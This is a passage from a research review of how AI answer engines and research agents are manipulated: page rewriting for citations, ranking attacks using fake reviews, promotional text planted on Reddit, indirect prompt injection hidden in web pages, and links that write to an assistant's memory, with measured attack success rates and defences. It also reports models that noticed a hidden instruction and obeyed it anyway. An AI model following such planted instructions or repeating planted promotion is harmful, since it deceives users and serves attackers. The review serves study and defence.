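All of these tests gave the model a fixed set of pages that included the rewritten one. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes this as the standard way to compare GEO methods, because it separates the effect of an edit from changes in retrieval. But the tests are less useful to a company deciding whether to rewrite its pages, because they leave out retrieval, the step at which most pages fail.

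Kim and colleagues restored that step in SAGEO Arena, their replica of a complete answer engine. For each of 2,700 queries, they ran the engine once and picked a page at random from the ten that reached the writing model, GPT-5-mini. They rewrote the page with one of ten methods, returned it to the index and ran the query again. The table gives averages over the ten methods, except in the last row.

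| What they rewrote | In the first 20 at retrieval | In the top ten after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Main text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Titles, headings, descriptions and labels | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| Both, with advice for each stage | 75% | 80% | 58% |

Rewriting the main text made a page slightly less likely to appear in the answer. The first pass selected pages by matching words, and some rewrites removed the words people search for. One replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" with "somnolence". The worst method, a set of rules learned from the preferences of answer engines, lowered the citation rate from 50 to 39 percent. It made pages much longer, so keywords made up a smaller share of the text.

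Titles, headings and descriptions helped pages get retrieved because they are short and full of search terms. But when Kim and colleagues asked the model for the exact passages behind its citations, most came from the main text. The method in the last row therefore puts names, numbers and key terms into the titles and descriptions, and the main claim at the start of the text. It raised the citation rate by 8 percentage points, the best result in the test.

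The losses may be smaller in commercial engines. When Kim and colleagues replaced the word-matching search with one that matches by meaning, rewriting the main text reduced a page's presence in the first 20 results by 2 percent, compared with 9 percent under word matching. The study's design also biases the results against rewriting. All the chosen pages had already reached the writing model, so an edit could push a page out of the top ten but not bring one in. A company whose page ranks fifteenth has less to lose and might do better than these averages suggest.

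### Text tuned to win a product ranking

*Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports far larger effects from a more aggressive method called CORE. Its test set, ProductBench, covers 3,000 products in 15 categories, each with the ten products that Amazon's search returned for it. The researchers asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok-3 to rank each list of ten. CORE added text to the description of the product being promoted, which was always the last on the list.

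Without the added text, the product never reached the top five. With the most effective type of text, the product ranked first in 80.3 percent of trials, in the top three in 86.6 percent, and in the top five in 91.4 percent. GPT-4o and Claude 4 responded most to text that imitated a buyer's reasoning, while Gemini and Grok responded most to text that imitated a customer review. The second type is a fake review, so a seller who used it would deceive customers as well as the model.

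A model that ranked ten products at random would put the last one in the top five half the time. The starting rate here was zero, so these models were mostly repeating Amazon's order, which agrees with Puerto and colleagues' finding about position. Jin and colleagues therefore started from the point where there was most to gain.

CORE also had advantages that sellers lack. It had access to the query and all nine rival products, and it revised the text repeatedly after checking the model's ranking. A seller can't know which rivals an engine will retrieve for a user's question. Martinez adds that the test didn't measure whether an engine would find the product.

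CORE succeeded where ordinary rewriting failed partly because Jin and colleagues gave it more freedom to edit. Puerto and colleagues allowed only general improvements to a page, made without knowing the query. In *Humanity's Last Choice*, Wen and colleagues argue that such differences make GEO scores hard to compare, since a higher score may reflect only greater freedom to edit. They want every benchmark to specify which parts of a source a method may change, what kinds of edits it may make, and what it must leave intact.

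### When rivals optimize too

A technique that works for one company may stop working once its competitors adopt it. Puerto and colleagues tested this with their two best techniques in shopping and video games, raising the share of competing pages that used them from 10 to 100 percent. The first pages to use them moved up, but the average gain shrank towards zero as more pages did the same.

When every page optimizes, the average gain has to be about zero, because one page can move up a ranking only if another moves down, and shares that add up to 100 percent can't all grow. Individual pages can still gain or lose. When Aggarwal and colleagues added references to all five pages at once, the page that Google had ranked fifth gained 115 percent on average, and the top page lost 30 percent. They see this as a chance for small publishers to compete with large ones, which seems optimistic because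 fifth place on Google is already a good position and they didn't test pages outside the top five.

*Beyond the Vacuum* shows why companies might optimize anyway. Each test page competed with four others, and from zero to all four of those had undergone GEO. An unedited page had 20.0 percent of the answer when no rival optimized, and averaged 18.0 percent across all levels of competition. Every technique averaged more than that. Yet when all four rivals had optimized, a page that used one simple technique got a smaller share than it would have had if no page had optimized. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each publisher gains by optimizing whatever the others do, but publishers as a group gain nothing.

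The paper's own tool, which reads the rival pages and chooses a combination of 15 techniques to suit them, performed better under competition. It raised a page's share to 32.6 percent when rivals were unoptimized, and that share fell by only about a ninth when all four had optimized. But none of the simulated rivals used the same tool, so the test can't show whether its advantage would last if they did.

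### Evidence from real brands and websites

The largest set of field data comes from a company that sells GEO services. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (Kumar, 2026) analyses more than 100,000 answers about more than 100 brands, which Kumar's company, Ranqo, collected from five engines between March and May 2026. Most of the questions were about a type of product and did not name a brand. When Ranqo first checked, household names such as Nike and Stripe appeared in 73 percent of the relevant answers, established mid-sized brands in 44 percent, and small or niche brands in 11 percent.

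This gap probably reflects fame rather than optimization, since models learn about Nike in training and find it on many web pages. The brands are also the ones that Ranqo tracks, not a random sample. Kumar acknowledges that the main limitation is that the data don't show whether following Ranqo's recommendations makes a brand appear more often, and the paper proposes experiments to test this.

Comparison lists received about 21 percent of all citations in the data, more than any other type of page, which may explain why marketers like them. But a citation often doesn't lead to a recommendation, as Lily Ray's test of Google's answers showed. Providers can also quickly change what they cite, and such a change can outweigh anything a publisher gains by editing a page. Seer Interactive, a marketing agency, found that ChatGPT's citations of comparison lists fell by 30 percent between December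 2025 and January 2026. Over roughly the next two months, the average number of citations in ChatGPT's answers about brands dropped from 4.95 to 2.96, according to Built In's *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search*.

The most careful study of actual visitors, *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (Watanabe and Nakayashiki, 2026), covers a single site. Watanabe and Nakayashiki work for Glasp, which runs the site. It has hundreds of thousands of pages of questions and answers about YouTube videos. In January 2026, Glasp began turning the titles of these pages into questions and putting a short answer at the top of each page. It also merged duplicate pages and created new ones where AI crawlers had requested addresses that didn't exist. It left the rest of the site unchanged.

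By May, visits from ChatGPT had grown 6.1-fold in the edited section and 3.5-fold in the rest of the site, where the rise came from ChatGPT's own growth. The ratio between the two is about 1.75. The edited section had already been gaining on the rest of the site by about 11 percent a month, so Watanabe and Nakayashiki also fitted a model that allows for this trend. They estimated the January jump at a factor of 1.82, with a 95 percent interval of 1.31 to 2.54.

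As a check, they also ran the model on dates in 2025 when nothing had happened. It sometimes produced similar jumps (p = 0.16), so chance remains a reasonable explanation. They call the effect suggestive, which seems right. The two parts of the site also differ in content, and some of the extra visits may have gone to the new pages rather than the rewritten ones. The study is still a useful warning about the trade's success stories, because Glasp could have advertised a 38-fold increase by comparing its worst day with its best.

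Martinez reached a similar conclusion about the field as a whole in a survey of 45 studies, which runs to July 2026. He found strong evidence that changing a page can change how a model uses it once the engine has retrieved it. A close match with the question and a high position in the retrieved material have the most reliable effects. Explicit prices and recent dates help with some questions, while formatting alone does little. The evidence on traffic and sales is weak. No study in the survey showed a lasting effect, across several engines, on whether an engine finds a page or on what users do afterwards. Martinez worked alone and kept no full record of the studies excluded, so the survey may have missed some, but the Glasp result also shows that even the best traffic data can settle little.

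### The trade in AI recommendations

Companies are buying GEO despite this weak evidence. "Businesses are paying big bucks to get favorable mentions from chatbots," The Wall Street Journal wrote on 30 January 2026, as quoted in FloorDaily's *Search Engines Favor GEO over SEO* (2026). The sellers include search marketing agencies that have added GEO to their services, large software companies such as Adobe, and many startups. Investors have funded many of these startups, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Billion-Dollar Question Hangs Over the New AI Search Marketing Industry*. The question in the title is whether GEO differs from ordinary search marketing.

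The January article followed Evan Bailyn, who runs the agency First Page Sage. According to PPC Land (2026), the agency promotes makers of specialized products, such as hot tubs and industrial fittings, by placing statements that praise them on at least ten websites, which usually belong to other clients. This coordinated seeding has limits. One client wanted ChatGPT's answers to stop mentioning that the company was based in China, but Bailyn said the agency couldn't overcome existing coverage of the company's origins in major media. Nick Koudas, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told the newspaper that models are easier to influence on subjects they have little information about, which fits the research on data voids.

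Bailyn said that 44 percent of clients' referrals from other sites now came from AI systems. Other figures in PPC Land's article are far lower. For example, the marketing software company Ahrefs found that AI search brought 0.5 percent of website visits but 12.1 percent of sign-ups. Bailyn's clients may be unusual, or the agency may count differently, since referrals are only part of a site's traffic. Ahrefs and Bailyn both profit from interest in AI search. But the founder of Lorelight, which sold a service that tracked brands in AI answers, closed it in October 2025 after concluding that the brands that did well simply had good content, press coverage and a strong reputation.

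OpenAI told the newspaper that it takes steps to detect and disrupt low-credibility sources. Google said it has spent years protecting its ranking systems against manipulation. The New York Times reported that OpenAI also planned to sell advertisements alongside ChatGPT's answers, which would give companies an open way to pay for attention.

Vendors in China that post promotional articles in bulk charge from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands of yuan, depending on the type of product and the competition, according to BestHub. BestHub republishes summaries of technology blogs and isn't a strong source. The client pays the vendor rather than the chatbot's provider, so the answer carries no advertising label. In the network that Tang and colleagues mapped, clients who bought more articles did not clearly get more mentions.

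## Text planted on pages that AI systems already read

New pages often fail to influence an answer because no engine retrieves them, as happened to 15 of the pages Guerra and colleagues published. Someone who adds a sentence to a busy Reddit thread or a Wikipedia article largely avoids this problem, because search engines have already indexed the page and often rank it well. Such pages, along with YouTube comments and Quora answers, are called user-generated content because the public can add text to them.

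### Recurrence

An established page can also turn up for many differently worded questions. Its recurrence is the share of related questions for which an engine retrieves it. Suppose ten people ask, each in their own words, which dehumidifier to buy for a damp cellar. If an engine retrieves the same forum thread for six of them, the thread's recurrence is 60 percent, and one sentence planted in it could reach six answers. If the engine retrieves each new page for only one of the ten, a recurrence of 10 percent, a marketer would need at least six new pages to reach as many answers.

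Some real pages have a higher recurrence than this. Zhang and colleagues at Cornell found that Google's Gemini Deep Research cited one YouTube video for 19 of 22 questions about cancelling an American internet contract. The video's recurrence was at least 86 percent, since the agent may have retrieved it for the other three questions without citing it.

The researchers ran 176 questions in 11 topic groups, such as antivirus software, restaurants and cryptocurrencies, through three open-source research agents. They looked for user-generated pages that an agent retrieved for at least two questions in a group. STORM retrieved 163 such pages, Co-STORM 54 and OmniThink 40. Each agent retrieved at least one such page in at least 10 of the 11 groups. However, most groups consisted of one question and ten rewordings of it by a language model, which partly explains the overlap, since questions from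 real users would vary more.

### How much AI answers rely on user-generated content

User-generated content made up 17 to 23 percent of the pages that the three agents retrieved, and more than half of it came from Reddit. Wikipedia pages were too rare to conclude much about them. For commercial agents, outsiders can see only the pages cited, not all the pages retrieved. User-generated content made up 12.1 percent of Gemini Deep Research's citations, compared with 0.4 percent (3 of 748) for OpenAI's agent.

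In 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*, Zhang says that language models treat a random Reddit comment and a government website almost the same. OpenAI's figure suggests that its agent does distinguish between them, at least when choosing what to cite. But planted text could still influence the agent's research without being cited.

Political answers show a similar gap between providers. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) analysed 3,861 answers about the positions of 13 American and Japanese parties, collected in May 2026. It grouped the cited sources by how hard it would be for an outsider to publish there. The easiest group includes platforms and sites that people run themselves, so it is broader than user-generated content. It supplied at most 0.1 percent of GPT-5's citations,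 compared with 12.9 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash's citations on American parties and 17.2 percent on Japanese ones. Telling the models that the user was progressive or conservative made almost no difference.

The earlier *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines* (Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues, 2025) reports a share of about 30 percent for these easily published sources, but that figure fits only Gemini's answers about American parties. Gemini's share for Japanese parties was 19.9 percent, and OpenAI's was 7.2 percent. The later study used a newer Gemini model and different questions, so comparing the two studies doesn't show that Gemini's reliance on such sources has fallen.

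Citation counts also overstate how much these sources contribute. In Mochizuki and Noguchi's test, these sources accounted for 17.2 percent of Gemini's citations on Japanese parties but only 9.8 percent of the text. However, every question asked for a named party's position, which can usually be found on the party's own website. Answers about whether voters trust a candidate would probably draw more on forums.

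How often an AI system cites a site can change within days. Reddit's share of ChatGPT's search citations fell from an average of 3.83 percent in late July and early August 2026 to 0.52 percent in mid-August, according to Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026). The figures come from Promptwatch, a company that tracks AI citations, which warned that a fault in its data collection could have caused the drop. Over the same period, Reddit's citations fell by 31 percent in Google's AI Mode and by 11 percent in AI Overviews.

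Other companies that track citations report different levels. Profound put Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations at 1.8 percent in June 2025 and 1.2 percent that October, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). Promptwatch's figure for September 2025 was 3.2 percent. The marketing software company Semrush counted responses instead of citations and found Reddit in 11.3 percent of responses from three answer engines, according to EMARKETER's *Reddit’s GEO crackdown could raise the stakes for AI visibility strategies*. A share of responses can be much higher than a share of citations because each response can contain many links. If every response had ten links, a site with 1.2 percent of the links could appear in as many as 12 percent of responses.

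### What the planted text did

In their simulation, Zhang and colleagues added a recommendation for an invented product, service or business to chosen pages as the agents retrieved them. In the first test, they altered one page per topic, adding about 13 words to its search snippet. In the second, they altered three pages per topic, adding about 130 words to full Reddit threads, which had a median length of about 1,000 words.

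| Test and agent | Text reached the agent | Report named the invented entity, all runs | Report named it, when the text reached the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snippets, Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| Snippets, STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| Snippets, OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |
| Full threads, Co-STORM | 35.7% | 18.8% | 52.5% |
| Full threads, STORM | 75.6% | 30.7% | 40.6% |
| Full threads, OmniThink | 61.7% | 18.3% | 29.7% |

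The study's best-known figures come from the last column. According to the abstract, agents cited the planted content in 38 to 51 percent of reports after a 13-word addition. In the body of the paper, these are the rates at which reports named the entity, counting only runs in which the altered snippet reached the agent. Over all runs, the range was 22 to 37 percent. The abstract also gives 30 to 53 percent for altering an entire Reddit community, but in the body this range belongs to the test with three full threads. It also excludes runs in which the altered text didn't reach the agent. Over all runs, the range was 18 to 31 percent.

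In a separate test, the researchers altered the snippets of every page that an agent retrieved from a chosen community. Reports then named the entity in 51 percent of all STORM runs but only 20 percent of OmniThink runs, slightly fewer than when the researchers altered only one page. OmniThink is harder to influence, probably because it splits pages into pieces and uses only the three that best match each section of the report.

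The snippet test made things easier for the attacker because the planted words always appeared, making up about a third of the text that the agent received from that page. A real search engine chooses which words of a page to show and might show none of the planted ones. The test with full threads avoids this assumption, and its rates when the text reached the agent were not much lower. But the two tests' rates aren't directly comparable, because the second test also added ten times as many words and used more pages.

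All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and newer models may be less easily influenced by planted text. The researchers did not attack the commercial agents, so the high share of user-generated content in Gemini's citations shows only an opportunity for attack. They also didn't measure how long planted text would survive. Moderators might delete it before a search engine indexed it, or the page might drop in the rankings.

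### The supplement test

After the first version of the paper appeared in May 2026, moderators of supplement communities on Reddit said companies were already trying this. Zhang and colleagues then added their test on supplement questions. Only 10 percent of the reports in that test named the made-up compound they had planted.

The researchers attribute the lower rate partly to the greater variety of the questions, which would fit an effect that depends on the same pages recurring. Results from the original question set are also consistent with this. Its questions about weight-loss supplements produced at most one recurring user-generated page per agent, and the altered snippets for that topic reached none of the three agents.

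The 10 percent figure is for mentions, some of which may not be recommendations. In the example the researchers give, the report mentions that some users had switched to the compound for better results. A reader could still take that as a reason to look for it.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to block user-generated sites. Zhang and colleagues blocked eight of them for Co-STORM and reran all 176 questions. The agent did not search for replacements, so the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2 and the number of citations from 14.9 to 12.9. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth. The average grade fell only slightly, from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5.

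The abstract nevertheless says that blocking degrades the reports. The researchers argue that the grades mostly reflect how well the model writes and don't capture the loss of first-hand experience. That is plausible, since people who have tried to cancel a contract know things that the company's help page leaves out. But the researchers didn't ask any users to compare the reports, so how much blocking degrades them is unknown. Blocking also doesn't cover hacked sites or any public forum that isn't on the list.

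A language model could also check each search result for signs of manipulation. The researchers calculated that checking only user-generated results would increase an agent's model calls by 7 to 11 percent, and checking every result would increase them by 33 to 61 percent. They did not measure how many planted snippets such a check would catch. A false alarm would discard a genuine comment just because its author recommended a product.

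Filters for improbable text can catch garbled strings, but they failed here because the planted snippets were ordinary sentences. The researchers compared 300 of them with 300 genuine snippets of the same length, using three measures of how predictable the text was. Even on the measure that separated them best, the planted snippet was more predictable in about 68 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent by chance. A filter that removed unusual text would therefore discard genuine comments more often than planted ones. Reversing the filter to remove predictable text would also discard many genuine comments that happen to be well written.

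Checking the finished report didn't work either. Reports that named the invented entity were very similar to clean reports on the same question, with average scores of 0.86 to 0.89 on a scale where 1 means identical. Clean reports on different questions within a topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80 against each other. Two clean reports on the same question would probably be more alike than that, so this baseline may make the attack look harder to detect than it is. But a provider would rarely have a known clean report to compare against.

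A different approach is to keep returning the agent to the user's original question as it works. *FORGE* (Pan, 2026) tested this against planted documents rather than comments on existing pages. On ten questions, the method cut the study's own score for the documents' influence from 38.5 to 18.3 percent. It may be less effective against a planted comment that directly answers the user's question, such as a restaurant recommendation.

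### How communities have responded

In June 2026, the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies selling these products were using the community to influence AI search, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026) reports that members can still discuss both subjects in weekly threads. The rule also restricts people with genuine questions.

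The moderators may be right that the posts are meant to influence chatbots, but their examples don't prove it. One moderator showed 404 Media a deleted thread that appeared to come from an ordinary user asking for advice about cholesterol. The moderator believed that the makers of a health app had staged it to promote the app. A thread like that could be hidden advertising aimed at Reddit's own readers. The firms that openly sell Reddit posts as a way to change AI answers are better evidence that chatbots are a target.

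Zhang said that moderators can't easily tell planted text from a real user's comment, and can hardly ban restaurant recommendations because a language model might read them. Account behaviour may be better evidence than the text, as it was for the Chinese promotional network that Tang and colleagues mapped. Reddit says it examines signals from the moment someone creates an account and uses language models to find coordinated behaviour, according to The Star's *Reddit is cracking down on AI marketing slop with its own AI* (2026).

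Reddit's automated systems caught 25,000 spam posts and comments a day in the first quarter of 2026, and users' exposure to spam fell by 20 percent from a year earlier. The company attributes these results to better detection rather than a large increase in spam. But the figures cover spam of every kind and don't measure how much the systems missed. The exposure figure also counts only what people saw, and an AI system can use a comment that few people have read.

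Wikipedia's editors can undo any change, including the links to the Pravda network that Viginum found there, but they have to notice it first. In the Chinese edition, one editor wrote hundreds of false articles about Russian history that went undiscovered for more than a decade, until 2022.

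## Instructions hidden in web pages

Some publishers put instructions for AI models in their web pages, rather than planting recommendations for the models to repeat, as happens on Reddit. If a page falsely claims that a certain heat pump works at −30°C, a model can treat the claim as evidence and compare it with other pages. An instruction for any AI system reading the page to recommend the pump provides no evidence, and it works only if the model treats the page's text as instructions.

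Models can make this mistake because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved pages all reach them as one stretch of text, with no reliable boundary between instructions and other content. Security researchers call the technique indirect prompt injection, "indirect" because the attacker leaves the instruction where the system will fetch it rather than typing it into the chatbot. Developers try to prevent it by marking web text as separate from trusted instructions and by training models to give some instructions priority over others, according to *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42 security researchers at Palo Alto Networks.

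Text that instructs a model can also make a factual claim. Unit 42 counts the visible footer of a fake betting site as an injection. The footer presents the site as the official one and the only source to trust. A model that doesn't follow this text as an instruction may still treat its claims as fact.

Some hidden instructions tell an AI agent to do something, such as make a payment or delete files, and much security research concerns this danger. A Forcepoint researcher quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* says a browser AI that can only summarize is "low-risk". But someone who wants to change what AI systems tell people would target the summary itself.

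### From a 2023 paper to commercial search

Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection in 2023, in a paper about compromising real applications built on language models. Other researchers then tested whether it could steer recommendations. Li and colleagues cite two of these studies. In a 2024 study, Pfrommer's team used injected text to reorder the sources in conversational search engines, and in a 2025 study, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr biased Bing Copilot and Perplexity. Martinez reports that in one of the Nestaas team's tests, the manipulation raised the promoted item's success rate from 34.0 to 59.4 percent.

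According to Blockchain News, The Guardian reported in December 2024 that ChatGPT's search tool was also vulnerable. Providers have since replaced the models behind these products, so the early results show that the technique has worked on commercial engines, but not how well it works now.

### How many pages carry instructions

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed survey, *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases typical of such instructions. They checked the matches, partly by hand, because many were in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection. They confirmed 12,075 instructions on 9,676 pages, or about 8 pages in a million.

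Two search tools that scan internet servers directly brought the total to 15,387 instructions on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites). The researchers call their count a lower bound because the method misses unusual wording, most other languages, text inside images, and sites that show instructions only to AI systems.

Khodayari and colleagues sorted the instructions by aim. Some had more than one aim, so the rows add up to more than the total.

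| Apparent aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the system or spoil its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protect personal data or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Detect AI bots | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace the task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extract secrets | 13 | 10 |

Only about a tenth of the instructions (1,521) tried to promote anything. Even that share overstates how many publishers do it, because one site supplied 541 of them, repeating across 540 pages a demand that AI systems treat the page as authoritative and cite it. Another 502 were requests for positive reviews, and 48 promoted job candidates.

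About 87 percent of all the instructions were invisible to people. Some were in ordinary page text that the site had made unreadable, and others were in comments in the page's code or in labels meant for search engines. Just over half were in HTTP headers, technical information that a server sends with a page. The header instructions could not affect the answers of an engine that gives its model only the page's text.

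Unit 42 found a much larger share, 37.8 percent, in plain sight. The difference may come from what each team counted. Khodayari and colleagues searched for phrases that openly tell a model to drop its task, which site owners have good reason to hide, while Unit 42 also included persuasive text like the betting site's footer.

The two surveys also differ on what share of the hidden instructions is destructive. Attempts to destroy data made up 14.2 percent of the aims Unit 42 recorded, second to demands for irrelevant output at 28.6 percent. Khodayari and colleagues classified only 157 instructions, about 1 percent, as harmful commands. Their larger survey is probably the better guide to the web as a whole, because Unit 42 works from its company's security data and doesn't give the number of pages behind its percentages.

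Google published its own survey of Common Crawl in April 2026. It found pranks, such as invisible instructions for assistants to change their tone, along with business promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site sent AI readers to a page that never finishes loading. Some authors wanted AI summaries of their pages to include useful context, which Google considers benign. Most of the malicious examples looked like experiments or pranks by individual site owners.

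Google reports that malicious cases rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026 but gives no totals, so the increase could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300.

### Instructions to AI reviewers in scientific papers

In July 2025, The Guardian reported that scientists were hiding text in academic papers to get positive reviews from AI systems. Unit 42 cites this among cases it describes as low-impact or anecdotal. Conditions favor such text when a reviewer asks a chatbot to assess a paper, because the model may receive no other source that contradicts it.

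The authors want to influence a journal or conference, not what the public reads in answer engines. But if the paper is online, an engine could retrieve the same text when someone asks about the research. It is an open question whether that would make its summary more favourable.

### Links that write to an assistant's memory

Many assistants can now save facts and preferences from one conversation for use in later ones. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were exploiting this feature through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page, and also to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

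The defences described above are poorly suited to this method because they teach a model to distrust instructions in web pages, and here the instruction arrives in what looks like the user's own message. If the assistant saves the instruction, it could affect later answers without the assistant retrieving the company's page again. But each click reaches only one user, while a page in a search index can reach anyone who asks a related question.

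Microsoft examined links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 real companies, including health and finance businesses and one security vendor. It traced the practice to free software that makes such buttons easy to add. The most aggressive prompts tried to save whole passages of marketing copy.

These numbers measure attempts. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction or whether any recommendation changed. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that in multiple cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft also sells security products that can search for these links, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

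Planted memories may also lose influence as an assistant saves more. *MemoryDojo* (2026), a test of memory systems for AI agents, found that their effect weakened but did not disappear after the memory had filled with ordinary conversations, because more entries competed for retrieval. It did not test the consumer assistants targeted by the companies Microsoft identified.

### How often models obey

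Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 different instructions they had found on real websites. They asked 13 models to summarize the pages, giving each model four versions of every page. Models followed the instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 4.2 percent for small models and 0.6 percent for the two closed-source models (5 of 800 runs).

Models also followed the instructions more often when they received a page's plain text (3.9 percent of runs) than when they received its code (1.1 percent), which can reveal that a passage is hidden. Part of that difference may be due to long pages of code overloading some models, which then produced no usable answer. The plain-text rate may also understate how often models follow instructions they receive. If some of the 100 instructions were in headers or code comments, the plain text would have omitted them.

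The closed-source models pointed out the attack in 25.1 percent of runs, more often than the other models. But in six runs across the whole test, a model identified the hidden instruction and followed it anyway, once by switching to German.

Developers and security firms use stronger attacks, which they often revise after each failure. The table gives results from the firm Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and OpenAI's own results, reported in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*.

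| Model | Test | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 1 attempt | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 10 attempts | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Gray Swan, 100 attempts | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI's indirect tests | 3.32% |
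| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI's indirect tests | 2.94% |

OpenAI and Gray Swan used different attacks, so the table can't show whether Opus 5 is more resistant than GPT-5.6. The Opus 4.5 results may also come from a different Gray Swan test than the later results. In that earlier test, Opus 4.5 resisted attacks better than GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, whose attack success rates went as high as 92 percent.

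Repeating an attack helps less than the single-attempt success rate suggests. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7 percent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 99 percent of the time. The actual figure was 63 percent, so the model must have resisted some attacks consistently. Unlike these testers, the author of a web page needs the same fixed text to work on every system that reads it.

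Software around the model can block attacks that would succeed against the model alone. In Anthropic's browser tests, improved safeguards cut the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 percent. For Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, safeguards cut it from 7.03 to 2.09 percent, according to VentureBeat. The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. The programmer Simon Willison thinks training has made injection much harder, citing a public challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed to get a secret out of an email assistant running on Opus 4.6.

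Most of these tests try to make an agent do something harmful, such as reveal a password, so they are only indirect evidence of how hidden text affects recommendations. A model trained mainly to resist harmful instructions might be more likely to follow one that seems less alarming, such as a request to praise a heat pump. But the testers are also more skilled than most of the people who hide text on websites, so their attacks may succeed more often.

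Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* comes closer to testing a recommendation. The security company found a fake version of DeBank, a site for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, with hidden text instructing AI systems to rank it first. Zscaler asked 26 models which sites were trustworthy. None judged the fake trustworthy when they also had the real site's page. GPT-5.4 did when its other sources didn't include the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did when it had only the fake page.

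As with data voids, the fake page did better when the models had less to compare it with. But Zscaler didn't test the page without its hidden text. The page also carried false labels naming the real company as its publisher, and those labels alone might have fooled the two models.

### Whether this is coordinated seeding

Most hidden instructions don't count as coordinated seeding because they aren't meant to change what AI systems tell people about a subject. For example, a site owner who tells bots to output random numbers is trying to disrupt them, and a photographer who forbids AI training is trying to protect their work. Promotional instructions are meant to change what AI systems tell people, and they usually address any system that reads the page, but there is usually no evidence that they are part of a wider plan.

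Repeated wording is weak evidence of coordination. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95 percent of instructions, but they say their data do not show coordination. People can copy a joke or install the same software without working together. One template, which asks for endless repetition of a fixed string, appeared on 1,018 hosts. A particular type of header appeared on 1,017, so the two groups probably overlap almost entirely, perhaps under one operator. The use of this template could well be coordinated, but its aim is disruption.

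The site that demanded citations on 540 pages is a better candidate, since it used the same instruction on all of them and addressed AI systems in general. A company with memory-planting buttons probably qualifies too if it put them on many pages and made versions for several assistants. But each of the 31 companies was promoting itself, so they don't amount to a single campaign.

Zscaler found the clearest sign of a linked operation when it traced a payment scam to an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site. The account had ten repositories pointing to similar websites with hidden instructions. One of those sites also appears in Unit 42's list from March. The scammers tried to rank well in search and to make AI agents pay for a worthless licence, so their main aim was to trigger a payment rather than to change an AI's answers.

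### Orders compared with ordinary text

In tests, plain text has succeeded much more often than the instructions found on real websites. In the data-void experiment by Guerra and colleagues, traces of planted pages appeared in 31 percent of answers. Li and colleagues rewrote pages without adding instructions or false statements, and answers used them in about half of the tests run without defenses. The instructions from real websites that Khodayari's team tested succeeded in 1.6 percent of runs.

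The gap between these results exaggerates the real difference, because the studies defined success very differently. An instruction counted as successful only if the model followed it instead of summarizing, while Li's attack counted as successful if the model merely used the source. Many of the real instructions also asked for absurd things that a model has no reason to do. The Nestaas team's gain of 25 percentage points suggests that instructions written to influence a recommendation can work much better, at least on older engines.

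Hidden instructions also carry risks that ordinary promotion doesn't. A filter can look for invisible text or typical commands, and Google's spam policy already forbids invisible text meant for search engines. A model may warn the user about the attempt, which would embarrass a company trying to sell to that user. Text that only praises a product contains much less for a filter to detect, and the model can use it without following any instructions.

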